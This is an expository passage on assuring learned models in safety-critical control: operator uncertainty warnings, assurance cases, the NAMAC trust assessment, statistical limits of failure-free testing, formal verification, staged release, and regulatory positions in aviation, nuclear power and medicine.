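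Abstention also reduces people's workload by sending them only the cases that need them. In the image-labelling experiment, people relied too much on poorly calibrated predictions, and they may also follow a prediction that the model has marked as doubtful. This is a reason to hesitate over Kompa and colleagues' proposal to keep the output visible. A hospital could hide the output until the doctor has recorded a first opinion, but that takes extra time, and in an emergency the delay might do more harm than over-reliance on the model.

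The objection about blame is harder to answer by improving the display. A manufacturer that displays "8% chance of failure" can later say it warned the operator, even if the operator could do nothing about it. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause, although Uber's software had also failed to predict the collision in time. An uncertainty warning can put an operator in the same position more easily, because it passes on both the difficult cases and the responsibility for them.

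The FDA partly addresses this by saying that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it. By that reasoning, a manufacturer whose model misses a disease in one group of patients may have to fix the model or exclude that group, as well as mention the problem on the label. NASA instead requires its analysts to give decision-makers an assessment of the risks of using a result and the reasons for accepting them, so if something goes wrong, there is a record of what the analysts knew beforehand.

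For the compressor, the warning is fair to the operator only if an action is available and the operator has the time and authority to take it. "Inspect now" fails this test on a night shift with no inspector, which is why the report also permits a shutdown. The warning is also unfair if the operator has to wake a manager for permission and the manager takes an hour to answer.

Managers also have to judge a shutdown by whether the operator followed the rule, not by the outcome, since most shutdowns will prove needless. If they reprimand operators for each needless shutdown, operators will learn to wait for a higher rating, whatever recommendation is on the screen. An operator who keeps the plant running at a 4% rating to avoid criticism accepts an expected loss of $400,000 to save $50,000. Recording the rating and the permitted action at the time of each decision protects the operator and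 lets managers check later whether the threshold was wrong.

A plant can test a display before relying on it. For medical images, the FDA describes reader studies, which compare how well doctors perform with and without a device. The plant could similarly put operators in a simulator, randomly show some the short message and others the bare "92% confident", and compare the total cost of their shutdowns, inspections and missed failures. Unlike a questionnaire about trust, this would measure the quality of their decisions. But to get enough data in an afternoon, the simulator has to produce failures far more often than the real compressor does. Operators who have just seen three failures will probably take the next warning more seriously than operators who have gone a year without one.

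## The evidence needed before a model may control

A model with control acts whether or not anyone agrees, so its owners need evidence before they give it control. They have to state their claim, show what supports each part of it, and decide how much doubt they can accept.

### An assurance case for the furnace

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. "The furnace controller is safe" is too vague. The plant could claim instead:

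*Within the tested range of loads and fuels, the learned controller, with its monitor and fallback, lets the tube pass 650 °C at most once in 1,000 years of operation.*

The claim depends on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the tested range | Number of records in each operating state; thermocouple certificates | One thermocouple supplied every temperature, so all the records may share a bias |
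| The model keeps the tube below 650 °C | Simulated runs, including sensor and valve faults | The simulator assumes a clean tube |
| The uncertainty estimate widens when errors are large | Coverage on fresh measurements, state by state | Few measurements come from tubes with scale inside |
| The monitor acts in time | Tests that start at the edge of the safe set, with a separate thermocouple | Scale may make the tube go on heating for longer than the monitor's rule allows |
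| The fallback is safe | Fuel-trip tests; hazard analysis of nearby units | Nobody has tested a trip at full load while another unit needs the heat |

Three of the five doubts involve scale. An assessor who read the rows one at a time might accept each one, but a scaled tube could cause the model, the uncertainty estimate and the monitor to fail together. The plant could inspect the tube regularly and make the inspections a condition of the claim.

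Shared doubts also make it hard to quantify confidence in the whole argument. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims and the doubts are independent, the confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that such doubt is inevitable and that much of it is epistemic, so expert judgement will keep a role. Even a small doubt can outweigh the number in the claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a safety function fails in at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but cannot say how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case it then fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

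0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1%

This is about a hundred times the claimed figure. To support the claim, the expert needs either much less doubt or a limit on how badly the function can perform if the argument is wrong.

### The trustworthiness assessment of NAMAC

The developers of NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to reactor operators, have tried to calculate this kind of confidence. *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) assesses a simplified version with only the diagnostic twin, the forecasting twin and the checker that compares the forecast with the reactor. It considers only whether the recommendations are correct and assumes that they always arrive on time.

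They broke correctness into smaller claims and linked these in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that support it. For the system as developed, they rated eight properties from the available evidence and converted each rating into a belief of 100% for "high", 70% for "medium" or 20% for "low".

| Part of the digital twins' adequacy | Weight | Ratings | Average belief |
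|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | Geometry medium, physics medium, validation low, simulator uncertainty low | 45% |
| Training | 30% | Training plan medium, tuning high | 85% |
| Assessment | 20% | Twins' uncertainty low, whole-system risk low | 20% |
| Requirements | 10% | Assumed adequate | 100% |

The weighted average is 57.5%. Wang and colleagues report a higher figure, a 70% belief that NAMAC can provide correct recommendations, because they also gave weight to the system's structure, which they assumed to be adequate. Their result implies that this weight was about 30%.

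Averaging lets strong evidence in one area make up for missing evidence in another. NAMAC was trained on simulated data and relies on the simulator's peak fuel temperature, which nobody had checked against experiments. If the rating for validation fell from "low" to no evidence, the overall belief would drop by only about 1.4 percentage points. That drop is too small for a system whose knowledge comes from the simulator.

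For the system in operation, the researchers used a stricter rule, under which a claim holds only if everything that supports it holds. They assumed that the checks on the sensors, the data coverage and the forecast had all come out well, and then multiplied their confidence in what those checks rely on:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 79%

The two factors of 0.9 are judgements about whether the checker's limits are right, while the factors of 0.99 come from tests of the data-coverage detector. If the researchers had chosen 0.99 for the limits too, the result would have been 96%.

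The 79% for NAMAC in operation and the 70% for its development come from different rules, so the higher figure does not mean that NAMAC is more trustworthy in operation. Multiplying the eight development ratings would give a belief of about 0.05% instead of 70%. Neither the 79% nor the 70% is a measured success rate, so a regulator could not compare either with a limit on failures per demand.

The assessment is more useful as a list of weaknesses than as a score. It identifies the main gaps in development as the simulator's validation, the twins' uncertainty and the risk of the whole system. For operation, it identifies the checker's limits as the first thing to improve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assessment is subjective and argue that their method at least makes the subjectivity visible. Even a better score would apply only to a system that advises operators.

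### What failure-free testing can show

A plant could try to avoid these judgements by testing the complete system until the results speak for themselves. Suppose it passes n independent trials without a failure. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Target | Clean record needed | Time on one system |
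|---|---|---|
| 0.002 per demand (the gas turbine's trip) | 1,500 flashbacks | 15,000 years, at one flashback every 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands | Depends on how often demands occur |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this 95% confidence means a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting its target, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

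"Uncertainty and Assurance for Machine Learning in High-Regret, Safety-Critical Applications" puts the expected rate of fatal accidents for successful self-driving cars at perhaps one per 10 billion miles. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

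Each failure during the test increases the number of trials needed. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so meeting a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. With two failures, it takes about 63,000.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. A furnace controller that runs 100 times a second makes a million decisions in under three hours, but nearly all of them concern the same state of the same tube. An unreliable system could also pass a long run of tests if they were all alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when trials may be related, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can even lose confidence as successes accumulate.

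### The case against proving very low failure rates

In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing can show that aircraft and similar systems meet their required failure rates. The requirements are reasonable, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

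Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the average time to first failure is 10 billion hours, so testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach its target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs they examined, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

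The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs and the system takes a majority vote. If the failures are independent, at least two fail together in about 3 of every trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A second neural network trained to check the first could have the same weakness in fog, even if a different team built it.

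Testing cannot easily rule out such shared failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. If engineers concluded from this that the programs were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with no useful belief about a system that then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

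t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. The developer's good record adds less than one might expect. If ten earlier projects all met their targets, similar reasoning gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance, or about 92%. The paper concludes that the problem is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix.

Both papers are about conventional software, but their calculations treat the system as a black box, so they apply equally to a trained model. Machine learning makes assurance harder by removing some of the other evidence. A network's weights do not contain a readable set of rules, so engineers cannot inspect its logic line by line as they can with a conventional program.

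### Prior evidence, independent safeguards and simulation

Zhao and colleagues reply that assessors rarely start with no knowledge. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor state a limited belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000". Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion.

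Write θ for the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and p for the higher limit the assessor wants to establish. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the limit holds is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an ε of 1 in 100,000, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
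| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing at this level, but it is not enough for the strictest targets. Establishing a rate of one failure per billion hours would still take about 95,000 years of operation without a failure, even starting with 90% confidence that the true rate is ten times lower than that.

The reply depends on the prior confidence being justified and the system staying the same during the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the verification of simple safety subsystems, failure-free simulation and the record of similar systems. For the furnace, a well-tested fuel trip would make 90% confidence reasonable, but the network's accuracy in the laboratory would not.

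Safeguards lower the reliability that the model itself needs. A system could meet a target of one failure per billion hours if its controller gave a dangerous command at most once in 100,000 hours and an independent safeguard missed at most 1 in 10,000 of those commands. Testing both would be expensive but possible. The controller would have to run for 300,000 hours without a dangerous command, which would take about four months on 100 furnaces, and the safeguard would have to stop 30,000 dangerous commands in a row.

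This argument assumes that the controller and the safeguard fail independently. If they use the same sensor, the safeguard might miss 1% of the commands it should catch, and the system would then fail 100 times as often as the target allows. Butler and Finelli accept that physically separate hardware can fail nearly independently, so the argument is much stronger for a fuel trip with its own thermocouple than for two networks that use the same camera.

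Simulation can provide more examples of rare events. Suppose the furnace loses coolant flow once in 100,000 hours, and the learned controller then lets the tube overheat 2% of the time. An ordinary simulation would show one such failure in about 5 million hours. Engineers could instead simulate 1,000 losses of flow, see about 20 failures, and multiply by the frequency of the event:

(20 / 1,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 2 in 10 million per hour

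This is a simple case of importance sampling, which samples dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that researchers have used such methods to test complete autonomous vehicles, but that the methods usually need detailed data or a validated simulator.

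The estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the event's assumed frequency and the simulator. If coolant flow fails ten times as often as the engineers think, the true failure rate from this cause is ten times their estimate. If scale never forms in the simulated tube, the engineers will learn nothing about scale from a billion simulated hours.

Simulation works best for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test took a tenth of a second, testing could show that a program with one input a day meets their aircraft-level reliability target in about 1.3 years. A flight controller that acts ten times a second would need more than a million years of testing at the same speed. A reservoir's daily release rule is therefore much easier to test than a car's steering, although the test would still rely on simulated floods.

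### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks a neural network on one input at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically that every input in a specified set leads to an acceptable output, so it can cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

Suppose a very small network turns a scaled temperature error x, between 0 and 2, into a fuel command:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

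The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the limit, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

The verifier can then split the problem at x = 1. Below that point, the second term is zero, so y equals x and is at most 1. Above it, y is x − (x − 1), which equals 1. The limit therefore holds for every input.

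Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 50 units that need splitting could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating tighter bounds and splitting only where necessary. The method suits small control networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 such units each.

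Networks that interpret images are much harder to verify. The National Academies reviewed the field using the 2023 edition of an annual competition and judged verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The competition's benchmarks used small images, and even medium-sized networks could need too many splits. The National Academies also consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models.

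The leading verifier of that period, α,β-CROWN, won again in 2024 and 2025. It outperformed its competitors on the chosen benchmarks, which is a much weaker result than verifying a car's complete vision system.

The choice of property to verify limits a proof as much as the network's size does. A typical proof shows that a label stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. Such a limit doesn't describe how fog changes an image. The National Academies suggest using a generative model to learn how changes in the weather alter images, then verifying the network against those changes. Whether the proof applies to real fog would then depend on how closely the generated fog resembles it.

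Littlewood and Strigini object more generally that a proof applies to a formal description, not to the physical product. A proof that the furnace controller never requests more than 80% fuel is valuable because it holds for every sensor reading in the specified range. But it does not show that 80% fuel is safe in a scaled tube, or that the valve will move as commanded. In the assurance case, the proof supports part of the sub-claim about the model and none of the other four sub-claims.

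### Staged release

Some doubts can only be resolved by using the system. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem for self-driving cars. Only large-scale operation can provide enough data for high confidence in their safety, but developers cannot justify operating at that scale without already having that confidence. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and safety culture.

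A staged release limits the damage a model can do while engineers gather evidence. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) recommends one for large models in high-consequence settings such as fusion control and power grids. Engineers first test the model with a detailed simulator, then on the actual control hardware, and then in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its outputs have no effect. They set the acceptance criteria before the tests begin.

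For the furnace, the stages after the simulator and hardware tests could look like this, with invented figures.

| Stage | What the model may do | Entry criteria | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Nothing; the plant records its proposals | It meets the preset limits in the simulator and on the control hardware | An unsafe proposal in a familiar state |
| Advice | Recommend a burner setting | 300 shadow days with no proposal that the monitor would reject | Operators find an unsafe recommendation |
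| Limited authority | Move the burners by up to 5% from the operator's setting | 300 further days, including 30 with a scaled tube; successful trip tests | An unexplained monitor intervention |
| Wider authority | Use the full burner range, within the safety filter | 1,000 days of limited authority with no unexplained intervention | An unexplained intervention, an overdue tube inspection or a change of fuel |

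The stages before wider authority take more than four years but provide only modest evidence. If the days are independent, 1,000 days without an unexplained intervention put an upper bound of 0.3% on the daily chance of one, or about one a year. To meet the claim of one overheated tube in 1,000 years, the monitor and fallback may then fail in at most about 1 in 1,100 demands. Demonstrating this would take about 3,300 trip tests without a failure. The plant's case therefore depends mainly on the safeguards, even after a successful trial of the model.

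Even this bound applies under wider authority only if the controller meets similar conditions there. Shadow operation also cannot show how the furnace responds to the model's commands, because those commands are never carried out. The tokamak simulations by Shi and colleagues showed that good forecasts do not guarantee good control. Limited authority is the first stage that tests the controller and the live furnace together, so good shadow results are not a reason for the plant to shorten it.

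Researchers have also based the length of each stage on evidence from the previous one. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, which uses past safe operation to make a cautious estimate of the probability of avoiding failure over a limited future period. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites the argument that some form of this practice is inevitable for autonomous vehicles, because early safety claims have a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

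Without prior evidence, progress would be extremely slow. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after a system has run for 10,000 hours without failure, its chance of continuing without failure stays above 99% for only the next 101 hours. Limiting the model's authority is therefore essential, because it makes a failure during the next stage tolerable.

The records have to be detailed enough to support the decision to move to the next stage. Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were of each kind. They find that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

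Needless interventions are also hard to identify, because braking changes what happens next, just as treatment does for a patient. Analysts have to simulate the drive without the braking, so the evidence again depends on the simulator's assumptions.

A drop in interventions can also mislead. Human drivers may take over from an autonomous car less often because the car has improved or because they have stopped paying attention. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on the trend in takeovers, although they consider it useful for planning.

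Under the simple 3/n rule, a retrained model is a different system, so none of the old model's record counts as evidence for it. If the plant retrained its model every week, no version would run for more than 168 hours, which is too short to rule out a failure rate of 1.8% an hour. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry over earlier evidence, but these require a justified assumption that the change improved the model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an attempt to correct a fault can introduce a worse one.

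The National Academies' 2025 report on foundation models calls for requalification after any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions. It also calls for returning a model to shadow mode if new evidence shows that the model is no longer valid for its task. The plant must then be able to run without it. If the operators have forgotten how to set the burners and nobody has maintained the conventional controller, the operators may keep using a model that has failed its criteria.

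### What regulators accept

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all require stronger evidence as the consequences of a failure grow, but they treat learned models differently.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aircraft software must be traceable, which means developers must link each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the function meets it. They must also show that the software handles equipment failures and invalid inputs. A trained network fits this approach badly because its behaviour comes from data as well as from written requirements.

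Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation industry's guidance of the time, which set no numerical limits for software errors because no available method could confirm with enough confidence that software met them. Certification relied on the development process instead. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, especially at its highest safety integrity level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult.

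The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are developing guidance that adapts the existing principles to machine learning. EASA's 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on draft rules for AI trustworthiness. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics expects manufacturers to begin with narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly.

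Nuclear regulators have traditionally limited how reliable a plant may assume its software to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 UK draft under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed a lower failure probability had to add a separate safeguard. Such a cap makes particular sense for a learned model, because its developers might otherwise claim a tiny failure probability from a large but unrepresentative test.

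In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to consider both the consequences of a failure and the system's degree of autonomy. The principles are not binding and do not approve any type of model, so developers still have to satisfy each country's existing rules.

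The FDA has gone furthest in accepting learned models, having authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by early 2025. Many of them help clinicians interpret images, so their authorisation provides little evidence about whether a model could control a treatment by itself.

The FDA also has the clearest procedure for retraining. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may require one.

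| Document | Status | Effect on a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's rules on AI trustworthiness | Draft, opened for consultation in November 2025 | Would set requirements for machine learning in aviation |
| SAE/EUROCAE ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025 | Would give developers a process for certifying machine learning in aircraft |
| Joint nuclear principles | Published in 2024, not binding | Advise developers but approve no model |
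| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final since December 2024 | Lets manufacturers make authorised changes without a new application |

For example, the manufacturer of a scan-reading model could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it still detects at least 90% of tumours in a fixed test. This is much quicker than filing a new application for every update, but it relies more heavily on the test. Suppose the test has a 5% chance of passing a version that falls just short of the standard. If the manufacturer tried 20 such versions and the test results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers could also gradually fit the model to the test images if they reused them. A sound plan therefore needs fresh test cases and a limit on the number of attempts.
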